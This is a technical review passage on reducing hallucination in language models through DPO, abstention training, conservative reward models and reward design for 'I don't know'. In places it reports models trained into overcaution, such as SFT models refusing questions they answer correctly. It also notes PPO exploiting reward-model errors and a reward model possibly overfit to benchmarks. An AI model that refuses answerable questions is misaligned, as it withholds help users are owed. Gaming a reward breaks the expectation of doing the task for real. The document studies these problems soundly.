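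In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer true answers that the models rarely gave. This looks like the mistake in the FLAME pilot, but they report large gains. They explain hallucination as common facts crowding out rare ones. If a training corpus mentions that Brand A's shoes are red a thousand times more often than that Brand B's are blue, a model may learn to complete "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. PretrainRL lowers the probability of such common wrong answers so that the true one can become more likely.

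Liu and colleagues find the model's common answers with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step. They run it on a sample of questions of each type, such as "Who was the composer of...?", and collect the model's 20 most common answers. Each training question then gets the true answer as its chosen answer and five of those common answers, drawn at random, as rejected ones. The rejected answers are therefore ones the model often gives to that type of question, but not necessarily its mistake on that particular question. The loss combines DPO with ordinary next-token training on the true answer.

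The following table gives accuracy, in percent, on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 16.3 | 23.7 |
| DPO only | 9.7 | 13.1 | 15.7 |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0 | 38.5 | 13.4 |
| Both | 37.7 | 48.6 | 50.2 |

Liu and colleagues apply the method to pretrained models before any instruction training, arguing that later models have more rigid knowledge. Their own comparison gives this little support, because the pretrained Qwen3-4B gained only about two points more than its instruction-tuned version. Accuracy rose by 24.6 points versus 22.5 on PopQA, and by 25.6 versus 23.5 on a set of questions from Wikidata. The FLAME pilot also started from a pretrained model, with only a short round of SFT before DPO. A two-point advantage for early training cannot explain why Liu and colleagues found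 a large gain and the FLAME pilot found a large loss.

The tests differ much more. Liu and colleagues trained on about 13,000 PopQA questions and evaluated on a set of almost the same size from the same source, so they seem to have tested the facts they trained on. Lin and colleagues tested on people who were not in the training data. A model can pass Liu and colleagues' test by memorising answers, such as who composed *Shaft*, but memorising the 495 training biographies hardly helps with the 183 test biographies.

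Both results could therefore be right, since a model may learn the facts in reference answers and still become more likely to make things up about everything else. Liu and colleagues' general benchmarks wouldn't reveal this because they cover academic subjects, mathematics and reasoning. Most scores changed by less than three points, though BBH, a reasoning benchmark, fell from 71.8 to 66.1.

The table also shows that DPO alone lowered accuracy on PopQA for all three models, although it raised accuracy on the Wikidata questions. DPO can stop learning from a pair while the chosen answer is still very improbable. For the question "What is Yungay the capital of?", the correct answer, "Yungay Province", ranked 29th among a model's candidates, with a probability of about $5.6\times10^{-33}$. Suppose DPO with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies that probability by $e^{50}$ and leaves the rejected answer's probability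 unchanged. The loss for the pair is then close to zero, and the pair's influence on further training is about a seventy-fifth of what it was initially, but the correct answer's probability is still only about $3\times10^{-11}$. DPO can also reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less probable without making the chosen one more probable.

Yang and colleagues go further and argue that DPO can never teach an answer that the reference model gives almost no probability. This is strictly true only when the probability is zero, but a very low probability is still an obstacle in practice. They therefore run SFT on the corrected answers first, so that those answers are no longer improbable when DPO begins. With 4,800 training examples, their method gave an image-describing model a hallucination rate on the AMBER benchmark 13% lower than the best earlier method did with 16,000. The next-token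 loss in PretrainRL probably serves a similar purpose. Running SFT first may not work elsewhere, because Lin and colleagues also ran SFT on retrieval-assisted answers, apparently as the starting point for their DPO run, which still did harm.

### Preferring "I don't know"

Abstention is the only one of the five options that doesn't require a correct answer, so it can be used for questions the model always gets wrong, but deciding which questions those are is difficult.

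In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from the chat version of Llama 2 7B and counted how many contained the reference answer. A question counted as known if the share of correct answers reached a threshold. In the main experiment the threshold was 1.0, so all ten answers had to be right. Under this strict threshold, a model that says "Canberra" five times out of eight would learn to reply that it doesn't know the capital of Australia. At a threshold of 0.5, it would learn to answer.

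Cheng and colleagues first ran SFT on half of the data, with a correct sample as the target for known questions and a fixed refusal as the target for unknown ones. They then sampled from the resulting model on the other half to build preference pairs:

- For a known question, the model's correct answer is chosen and the refusal is rejected.
- For an unknown question, the refusal is chosen and the model's wrong answer is rejected.

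Without the pairs for known questions, a model could fully satisfy the training objective by refusing every question. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes a competition entry that used the same two kinds of pair.

The test set had 11,313 questions, 45% of which counted as known under the strict threshold. Cheng and colleagues call a response truthful if it is either a correct answer or a refusal to answer an unknown question. All figures below are percentages of all test questions.

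| Method | Correct answers | Refusals on unknown questions | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for "I don't know" | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 |
| SFT | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 |
| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 |
| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 |
| Best of ten | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 |
| SFT with a stated confidence level | 27.4 | 48.6 | 75.9 |

In "best of ten", a reward model picks one of ten samples from the SFT model. The last row combines the data from every threshold and adds a confidence level to each prompt, so a user can choose how cautious the model should be without retraining it.

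SFT made the model far too cautious. It refused about 43% of the known questions, which the original model had answered correctly ten times out of ten. These refusals made up 19% of all test questions. DPO recovered many of the lost answers, but its 39.3% is still almost six points below the share of known questions. The loss is probably larger than that, because the original model would also have answered some of the "unknown" questions correctly.

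Preference training did not improve the truthful rate on every dataset. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries not used in training, DPO reached 66.5% and PPO 65.2%, compared with 69.9% for SFT. The models answered more questions after preference training, which helped less on this set, where the model knew only a quarter of the answers. On questions about invented entities, the model refused 92% of the time with the prompt alone and 98% after DPO.

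With SFT, raising the threshold increased the truthful rate and reduced the number of correct answers. Some of that increase may come from the scoring, since a stricter threshold labels more questions as unknown, so more refusals get credit. Whether the loss of correct answers is acceptable depends on the use. A tool for looking up drug doses should probably refuse a question it would answer correctly only nine times out of ten, but a quiz partner shouldn't.

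The labels also have to fit the model being trained. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama on labels based on what another model, Baichuan2, knew, Llama refused about four fifths of the questions it could answer. The Baichuan2 data contained more refusals, which must account for some of this. The result is still a good reason to sample answers from the model being trained rather than reuse a ready-made list of hard questions.

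Liu and colleagues object that abstention only conceals a model's ignorance. This objection is fair when the model has learned the fact but fails to produce it, because rewarding its correct samples might make it produce the fact more often. When the model has not learned the fact, the alternatives to abstention are to train it on the fact from an outside source, with the risks already described, or to let it keep guessing.

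### Invented errors as rejected answers

A developer can also create the rejected answer by asking a language model to put errors into a correct one, instead of using the model's own mistakes. Chaduvula and colleagues did this to add false answers to their preference data. *TrueBrief* (2026) makes rejected summaries of documents by replacing names and other entities with related but false ones and adding baseless claims.

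Invented errors have some advantages. They can be made for any question with a known correct answer, including questions the model always gets right. The correct and wrong answers can be identical apart from the error, and nobody has to search for it. With strong models, most of the answers that a grader marks wrong may be correct, and invented errors avoid this problem.

Wrong answers generated on purpose don't always come out wrong in the intended way. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) asked GPT-4o for "marginally wrong" medical outputs, with a type of error drawn at random from a list of twelve. The list includes factual inaccuracy, but also spelling mistakes, excessive length and poor style, so many of the pairs don't train the model to be factual. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025),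 a model was asked to add an invented object to an image description. Without guidance on which object to invent, it added a true sentence about a kite, which made the pair useless. A program that swapped in other words produced absurdities such as a man holding cars. It worked better to have the model write a sentence about an object that was absent from the picture but often appears in similar ones.

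The main objection to using errors someone else invents is that the model may never make them, such as answering "Oslo" for Australia's capital. Yang and colleagues make this argument about image descriptions. They note that a method using only the model's own answers did much better than methods with injected errors or outside corrections. Those methods came from different studies, though, and also differed in their data and training settings. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) likewise reports that sampling from the model itself was important for keeping the pairs close to what it would normally write.

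*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) reports a similar result for error detectors trained on artificial mistakes. The detectors scored above 90% on new artificial mistakes, but further training on such data did not necessarily make them better at finding the mistakes that summarisation models actually made. A reward model trained on artificial mistakes could have the same weakness.

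Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison for factual questions. They kept the training the same and changed only the source of the rejected answers. When they used the most popular answers in the PopQA dataset, Qwen3-4B reached 24.8% accuracy and Qwen3-8B reached 35.5%. When they used the answers the model itself produced most often, accuracy was 37.7% and 48.6%. The gap of about 13 points in both models is good evidence that it matters whether the rejected answers are ones the model tends to give, although popular answers differ from errors that a language model inserts on request, and the test probably covered facts from training.

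## Reward models trained on the model's own errors

Checking a biography claim by claim is slow, and reinforcement learning needs a score for every new answer the policy writes. To save time, developers grade several thousand answers, train a reward model to predict the grades, and use it to score the rest. But the reward model is itself a language model with gaps in its knowledge, so it often scores claims it can't check.

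### Learning from grades without knowing the facts

With preference pairs, the reward model learns through the Bradley-Terry loss to score "Canberra" above "Sydney". It can also learn from single answers. Each answer then has a label $z$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is false, and the reward model outputs a probability $q$ that it is correct. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[z\log q+(1-z)\log(1-q)\big]$$

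Single labels allow training on questions the model always gets wrong, which provide no correct sample for a pair. They also give the score a fixed meaning. The pairwise loss can rank "Canberra" above "Sydney" without determining whether "Sydney" is better or worse than "I don't know", unless the data includes pairs with refusals.

Suppose the reward model never learned Australia's capital, or the answers to thousands of similar training questions. With single labels, it minimises its loss on those questions by giving every answer the same probability, equal to the share of answers that are correct. If 70% are correct, "Canberra" and "Sydney" both get 0.7.

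A reward model trained on pairs has a loss of 0.69 when it scores both answers equally. It can do better only if something other than truth, such as length or confident wording, predicts which answer is chosen. If the chosen answer is shorter in 80% of these pairs, scoring shorter answers 1.39 points higher cuts the average loss to 0.50. The falling loss would look like factual learning, but the reward model would only have learned to prefer shorter answers.

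### Blind guesses

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this idea into a general hypothesis about fine-tuning. (They are a different group from the Kang, Ni and Yao who proposed EVER.) When a model can't connect a question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do is a single "blind guess" for all of them:

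$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, and $s_i$ is the supervision for prompt $x_i$, such as a target answer or a reward. $P$ doesn't depend on the prompt. The hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model falls back on $P_{\text{unf}}$ when it is later given an unfamiliar question.

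To test this, Kang and colleagues first measured how unfamiliar each question was to the pretrained Llama 2 7B. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they measured how little probability the model gave to the correct letter.

They then ran SFT on MMLU with the target letters for unfamiliar questions split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards the same split, whichever letter was correct. When the targets were split evenly among all four letters, the predictions moved towards that split instead.

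On TriviaQA, they made "I don't know" the target for unfamiliar questions, and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. In a control run, they assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets to randomly chosen questions. That model also declined to answer, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. So the model learned when to refuse from which questions had "I don't know" targets, not from how many did. PPO gave similar results, with the policy drifting towards guesses or refusals depending on the reward for abstaining.

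Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one. They built two training sets for each benchmark. In both, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one set and all false in the other. As test questions became less familiar, the reward model trained on correct answers to unfamiliar questions gave scores closer to 1, even to false answers, while the one trained on false answers to unfamiliar questions gave scores closer to 0, even to correct answers.

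These training sets are extreme, since real data would contain both correct and false answers to unfamiliar questions. For such mixed data, the hypothesis predicts a score near the share of those answers that are correct. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that the hypothesis describes entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar.

### Why overestimates do more harm

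A reward model's blind guess affects what the policy learns to write. In their experiments on longer answers, Kang and colleagues gave an answer 2 points for every true fact and took away 3 for every false one. If the reward model thinks a claim has a chance $q$ of being true, the claim's expected contribution is

$$2q-3(1-q)=5q-3$$

which is positive when $q$ is above 0.6. (This assumes the reward uses the predicted probability directly.)

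A policy writing about an obscure painter could add that she studied in Vienna. Claims like this are true only 30% of the time, so each one should lower the reward by 1.5 points on average. If 80% of the unfamiliar claims in the reward model's training data were true, the reward model gives the claim a score of +1, and PPO trains the policy to add more such claims. If only 30% were true, the reward model gives it a score of −1.5, and the policy learns to leave it out.

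The reward model can also make the opposite mistake, scoring a claim at minus 1.5 points when claims like it are true 80% of the time and should score plus 1. The policy then leaves out a claim that is probably true, which makes the biography less informative but adds no falsehoods.

Including the bad claim loses 1.5 points and omitting the good one loses 1 point, so the two mistakes are similar in size on the reward's own scale. Overestimates are more worrying mainly because PPO optimizes for high scores. The policy produces more of whatever the reward model overrates, while claims the reward model underrates mostly disappear from the samples. In an earlier version of the paper, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note that overestimated rewards are also a common failure in offline reinforcement learning on simulated tasks.

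They call a reward model *conservative* if it avoids overestimating the reward on unfamiliar inputs. Their recipe for training one has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model to do the task, such as writing biographies.
2. Sample answers from it.
3. Grade the answers against a trustworthy source.
4. Train a reward model, starting from the same pretrained model, on the graded answers.

If the hypothesis is right, the recipe works because the writing model and the reward model lack the same facts. When the writing model lacks information about where a painter studied, it usually makes up a place, and the grader marks the claim false. The reward model lacks that information too, so most of the unfamiliar claims in its training data are false, and it learns to give such claims low scores. A writing model with more knowledge would have supplied many true claims that the reward model couldn't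 verify, teaching it that unfamiliar details tend to be true.

Whether a reward model is "conservative" therefore depends on the penalty. With plus 2 for a right guess and minus 3 for a wrong one, a reward model trained on a model's samples would still encourage guessing about unfamiliar details if more than 60% of the model's guesses were right, perhaps because the details were easy to guess.

### The experiment on biographies and plots

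Kang and colleagues tested the recipe on biographies and on the plots of books and films. They trained two reward models for each task, both starting from Llama 2 7B. One learned from Llama 2 7B's own answers, and the other from GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts. They graded all the answers with FActScore.

Each reward model had two parts, which the 2024 version describes in more detail. One split an answer into atomic claims, and the other predicted whether each claim was true. The predictions determined the reward for the whole answer. The training data for each reward model came from 10,000 graded answers, far fewer than FActScore would have had to grade if it had scored every PPO sample.

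When the two reward models scored new answers from the SFT model, the one trained on GPT-3.5's answers greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar prompts. The one trained on Llama's own answers didn't. PPO then started from the same SFT model in both cases. Kang and colleagues give the average share of facts that were true in the 2024 version:

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
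| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| PPO, reward model trained on Llama's own answers | 64% | 80% |

The two PPO models generated about the same number of true facts, so the difference came mainly from false ones. Training the reward model on Llama's own answers instead of GPT-3.5's cut the ratio of average false facts to average true facts from about 0.89 to 0.56 in biographies and from about 0.85 to 0.25 in plots.

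The answers were short, though, because the SFT targets were only the first sentence of each Wikipedia article. The SFT model's answer about the film *The Whales of August* included a town, two characters and the actresses who play them. The answer from the PPO model with the conservative reward was only that the film was a story about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. For the television puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model's answer included a made-up small yellow dog. The PPO model's answer mentioned puppets but called the show a series of short films. The experiment is therefore better evidence about leaving out details in a sentence or two than about writing a full biography.

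The comparison kept the prompts, the number of graded answers, the grader, the pretrained model and the PPO settings the same. But replacing Llama's answers with GPT-3.5's changed several things at once. GPT-3.5 was a stronger model, so its answers were probably more accurate. They may also have differed in length, phrasing and choice of detail. The reward model trained on Llama's answers also had an advantage unrelated to blind guesses, because its training data resembled the text that the policy would write.

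To separate these explanations, one could keep GPT-3.5's answers but delete the true claims that Llama doesn't know. The blind guess would be the likely cause if the overestimates disappeared, and the unfamiliar style would be more likely if they remained. Kang and colleagues didn't run this test. Their experiments on MMLU and TriviaQA support the blind-guess explanation because they changed the labels on unfamiliar examples directly, but in those experiments they didn't train a policy with the resulting reward models.

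Some separate evidence supports starting the reward model and the policy from the same pretrained model. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. The reward models that came from a different line of models than the policy often failed to improve it, even when they scored well on the benchmark. The tests covered general abilities, so they don't show that hallucinations increased. But Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text written by the model they were built from, which could lead them to penalise that model's errors less.

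In 2024, Kang and colleagues considered it impractical to call FActScore during PPO, but *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a similar metric, VeriScore, directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. It collected documents in advance and used the open model Qwen3-32B to extract and verify the claims. This avoids blind guesses by a trained reward model, but a directly computed reward can have other faults. Amatya and colleagues found that the reward in KnowRL, another of the five methods they examined, looks up Wikipedia pages by title, so its factuality term gives no signal on ordinary questions, which have no title.

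### Corrected answers in GPT-4's reward data

OpenAI used factual errors to train reward models before Kang and colleagues' work. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual, along with additional labelled comparisons, and trained its reward models on them to address what it calls open-domain hallucinations, or false statements about the world.

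For closed-domain hallucinations, where a model departs from a text it was given, GPT-4 produced the comparisons itself:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. It lists all the hallucinations in its answer.
3. If there are any, it rewrites the answer without them.
4. It checks the new answer for hallucinations. If it finds none, OpenAI keeps the original and the rewritten answer as a comparison pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

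Each pair contains the model's own error and its own correction, as in EVER, but the technical report describes this loop only for closed-domain errors, where GPT-4 could check its answer against the supplied text and didn't have to rely on memory.

OpenAI reports that its measures against hallucination raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from about 30% for an earlier version of GPT-4 to around 60%. It doesn't report the effects of the two kinds of data separately. TruthfulQA's questions are about the world and come without a source text, so the user-flagged answers and labelled comparisons seem more likely to have helped than the rewriting loop.

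### Training a reward model to prefer refusals

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, trained a reward model to rank a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. They call the method reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback. It starts with several samples per question from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and the number of correct samples determines the pair:

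- If all are correct, a correct answer beats a refusal.
- If some are correct, a correct answer beats a wrong one.
- If none are correct, a refusal beats a wrong answer.

This rule never teaches the model to refuse a question it sometimes gets right. Cheng and colleagues' rule could, because in their main experiment a single wrong sample was enough to label a question unknown.

Xu and colleagues used this rule on arithmetic problems, where a calculator can check the answers. For GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, they did not use the answer key and relied on agreement among the samples instead. They ranked answering above refusing if more than half of the samples gave the same answer, and below it if fewer than half did.

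The reward model first learned from general preference data and then from these pairs. The following table shows the percentage of new pairs it ranked correctly. "Known" pairs compare a correct answer with a refusal, "unknown" pairs compare a refusal with a wrong answer, and "mixed" pairs compare a correct answer with a wrong one.

| Training data | Arithmetic: known | Unknown | Mixed | GSM8K: known | Unknown | Mixed |
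|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General preferences | 73.9 | 49.9 | 55.5 | 95.0 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| General and arithmetic | 90.3 | 83.0 | 78.5 | 91.6 | 41.6 | 71.2 |
| General, arithmetic and GSM8K | 88.4 | 84.7 | 76.4 | 70.6 | 64.9 | 69.1 |

A reward model trained only on general preferences scored a wrong answer above a refusal on almost three quarters of the unknown GSM8K questions. PPO with this reward would encourage guessing.

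Training on the arithmetic pairs improved it a lot on arithmetic but much less on word problems. Adding the GSM8K pairs raised the score on unknown questions by 23 points and lowered it on known ones by 21. That looks more like a general shift towards refusing than an improvement in identifying which questions Llama can answer. The reward model also became no better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones on GSM8K.

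The results after PPO were more encouraging. On TriviaQA, Xu and colleagues compared their method with PPO that used the same prompts but the reward model trained only on general preferences. All figures are percentages of the 11,313 test questions.

| Model | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, no system prompt | 58.9 | 2.3 | 38.8 |
| PPO, general preferences | 51.7 | 11.6 | 36.7 |
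| PPO, with refusal pairs | 50.1 | 31.8 | 18.1 |

PPO with the refusal pairs halved the share of wrong answers compared with PPO on general preferences, while the share of correct answers fell by only 1.6 points. However, the share of correct answers was almost nine points lower than the original model's. Both PPO models answered fewer questions correctly than the original model, so none of the gain came from new knowledge.

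SFT on the chosen arithmetic answers generalised badly to GSM8K, where the model refused about 80% of the questions and answered only 4.7% correctly, compared with 17% for the PPO model with refusal pairs. A reward model may help because it scores the policy's own answers to word problems during PPO, whereas SFT on arithmetic gives the policy no feedback on word problems.

### How well reward models recognise false answers

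Benchmarks can test a reward model before anyone uses it for training. In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, the reward model scores one accurate and three inaccurate answers to a real user's question, so random scoring would succeed 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues kept only the questions for which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on the accurate answer, which removed about 30% of the questions.

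Some of the false answers were ordinary mistakes, and others came from models told to include subtle errors. The ordinary mistakes were harder for reward models to recognise. This adds to the evidence that deliberate errors are a poor substitute for a model's own mistakes, and suggests that a reward model may be less accurate during training than on a benchmark of deliberate errors.

The best conventional reward model in the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the accurate answer first 84.6% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, did so 75.5% of the time. Both scores are well above chance, but PPO gives the policy many opportunities to find the cases where the reward model is wrong.

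Training data affected factuality scores at least as much as model size. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same Llama 3.1 8B model on two sets of general preferences. The model trained on the Tulu project's set scored 75.4% on factuality, and the one trained on Skywork's set scored 62.5%. With the Tulu data, starting from a 70B Tulu model instead of an 8B one raised the score from 74.3% to 79.6%. A reward model can therefore fail to favour the true answer even when its base model has enough knowledge to recognise it, because it hasn't been trained to use that knowledge.

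A reward model's benchmark score is also a weak predictor of its performance on some factual tasks. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. The models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with their average results on the seven, at 0.87. The correlation was lower on PopQA, whose questions are about obscure subjects, where a reward model is most likely to be guessing.

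The labels in these benchmarks contain errors too. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the choices of 114 models and flagged items as probably mislabelled when more capable models were less likely to agree with the official answer. They flagged 10% of the factuality items in RewardBench 2.

Skywork's top-scoring reward model agreed with 78% of the flagged labels across the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. A reward model that was good at recognising truth should disagree with wrong labels. Land and Bikel suggest that the Skywork model's training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have optimised too closely for them. They couldn't check, because Skywork hasn't released the data. Either way, the model's score of 84.6% probably overstates how well it would recognise false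 answers to new questions.

They also flagged 32% of the items in the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, an older benchmark. Each item pairs a short correct answer with a detailed one that has factual errors inserted, and the official label marks the short answer as better. More capable models often chose the detailed one. Land and Bikel explain that its extra detail can outweigh the inserted error. That is a reasonable way to judge which answer is more useful overall, but a developer who wants a reward model to penalise false statements should keep the official label.

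## What a wrong answer should cost in reinforcement learning

A grader can label an answer as right, wrong or an abstention, but the developer has to decide how many points each label is worth. Those points set the minimum probability of being right at which an answer is worth giving. Training doesn't always produce the behaviour that would earn the most points, and the reasons start with how a single update works.

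### How one update lowers the probability of a wrong answer

Suppose we again ask the model for Australia's capital eight times, and it answers Canberra five times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the average reward is 0.25. GRPO gives each answer an *advantage*, which is its reward minus this average. Each "Canberra" gets 0.75, and each wrong answer gets −1.25. The update raises or lowers the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage.

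If these were the only three possible answers, one fairly large step could change their probabilities from 62.5%, 25% and 12.5% to about 75%, 16% and 9%. Sydney loses a larger fraction of its probability than Melbourne because it appears twice among the samples, so the update most strongly discourages the model's most frequent mistakes.

The version of GRPO in *TruthRL* also divides by the spread of the rewards:

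$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Here $s$ is about 0.97, so the division makes little difference, but it can matter a lot when most of the samples are abstentions.

PPO uses its value model's prediction in place of the group average, so in the simplest case the advantage is the reward minus that prediction. If the prediction is 0.25, PPO gets the same advantages as GRPO but needs only one sample.

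The two methods differ more when all eight answers are wrong. The group average is then −1, so every advantage in GRPO is zero and the rewards don't change the model. The same happens when all eight are right. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for teaching models when to abstain, lists this among the method's limits. PPO could still lower the probability of all eight wrong answers if its value model predicted a higher reward, such as −0.5. But as the value model learns that such questions usually earn −1, those advantages also shrink towards zero. Neither algorithm can reinforce a correct answer that is never sampled.

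A group with no correct answers can still train the model if it includes an abstention and abstaining earns more than a mistake. Suppose seven samples are wrong and earn −1 each, while one is "I don't know" and earns 0. The average reward is −0.875, so before any division the abstention gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125. If the abstention also earned −1, all eight rewards would be equal and the update would do nothing.

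### When answering beats abstaining

Let a correct answer earn $a$ points, a wrong one lose $c$, and an abstention earn $d$. If the model's answer has a chance $q$ of being right, answering earns $qa-(1-q)c$ on average. This is more than $d$ when

$$q>\frac{d+c}{a+c}$$

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, assuming that a right answer earns more than an abstention and that an abstention earns at least as much as a mistake. Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged.

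The table applies the formula to several rewards, including those of *KnowRL* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Kang and colleagues, costly abstention | 2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
| Kang and colleagues, free abstention | 2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |
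| *TruthRL* | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| *KnowRL* | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |

KnowRL's reward is stricter than TruthRL's, even though it subtracts only 1 point for a wrong answer. It gives 2 for a right answer and 1 for an abstention, so subtracting 1 from every reward leaves 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −2 for a wrong answer. *KnowRL* reports a 20.3% drop in the rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA for a 7B reasoning model, but Amatya and colleagues found little or no gain when they tried to reproduce the result.

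Kang and colleagues compared their two rewards by training Llama 2 7B with PPO. On MMLU, the model could pick one of the four answers or a fifth option, E, for abstaining. On TriviaQA, it could answer or say "I don't know". With both rewards, the model favoured the correct answer on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, it guessed at random more often if abstaining carried a 3-point penalty and abstained more often if there was no penalty for it.

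With a threshold of zero, guessing never does worse on average than abstaining, but the benefit can be small. When mistakes and abstentions both lose 3 points, a guess with probability $q$ of being right scores on average $5q$ points more than an abstention. The difference is 1.25 points for a blind guess among four options on MMLU and 0.05 points for a TriviaQA guess with a 1% chance of being right.

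Before running PPO, Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to abstain 50% of the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. This gave PPO abstentions to reward from the first step. Even a generous reward for saying "I don't know" has no effect on a model that never says it.

### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues prove that under ordinary benchmark scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. They compare models that guess to students who bluff in exams that don't penalise wrong answers.

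Their remedy is to add a *confidence target* $t$ to the instructions of each question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a threshold of exactly $t$. A target of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a target of 75% needs a penalty of 3, and a target of 90% needs a penalty of 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, which seems to be a slip, since 2 corresponds to 67%.)

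Some exams, such as India's JEE, have used penalties like these. Earlier hallucination tests did too, but mostly left the penalty out of the instructions. When the penalty is hidden, a model that answers readily will score best if the penalty is small, and a more cautious model will score best if it is large. Stating the penalty could let one model score best at every target by adjusting how readily it answers. An auditor can check whether a model does this by asking it the same questions at several targets and comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers.

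Kalai and colleagues propose this scoring for existing benchmarks because they think a few extra hallucination tests will have little influence while most popular benchmarks still reward guessing. The same scoring would also work as a reward in training. It would score only the model's decision to answer, whereas other rewards score the confidence the model states.

### What a three-way reward did

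*TruthRL* tested the reward with a 50% threshold by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. A comparison run used a two-way reward that treated abstentions as mistakes. The table gives average results on CRAG and three other question sets, as percentages of all questions, with the model answering from memory.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
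| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| SFT on reference answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Xu and colleagues' knowledge feedback | 24.9 | 34.7 | 40.4 |
| GRPO, two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by almost 33 points and raised abstentions by almost 34, while correct answers fell by about 1 point. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from abstaining, mostly on questions the model would have answered wrongly. The two-way reward produced more correct answers, but it removed every abstention and increased wrong answers by 10 points. With Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the three-way reward cut wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, while correct answers fell by 4 points.

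*TruthRL* reports in its abstract that hallucinations fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, but that result is for a model that was also given retrieved documents. The tests of individual design choices also supplied retrieved documents, so they are weaker evidence about how a model answers from memory.

One of them varied the points for abstaining. The last three columns give percentages of CRAG questions.

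| Points for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts. *TruthRL* concludes that zero points is the best reward for abstaining, but its main measure is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. That measure also gives abstentions zero points, so it favours a model trained that way. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much a mistake harms the people who use the model. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 lowered the share of correct answers by 6.1 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by 3.6.

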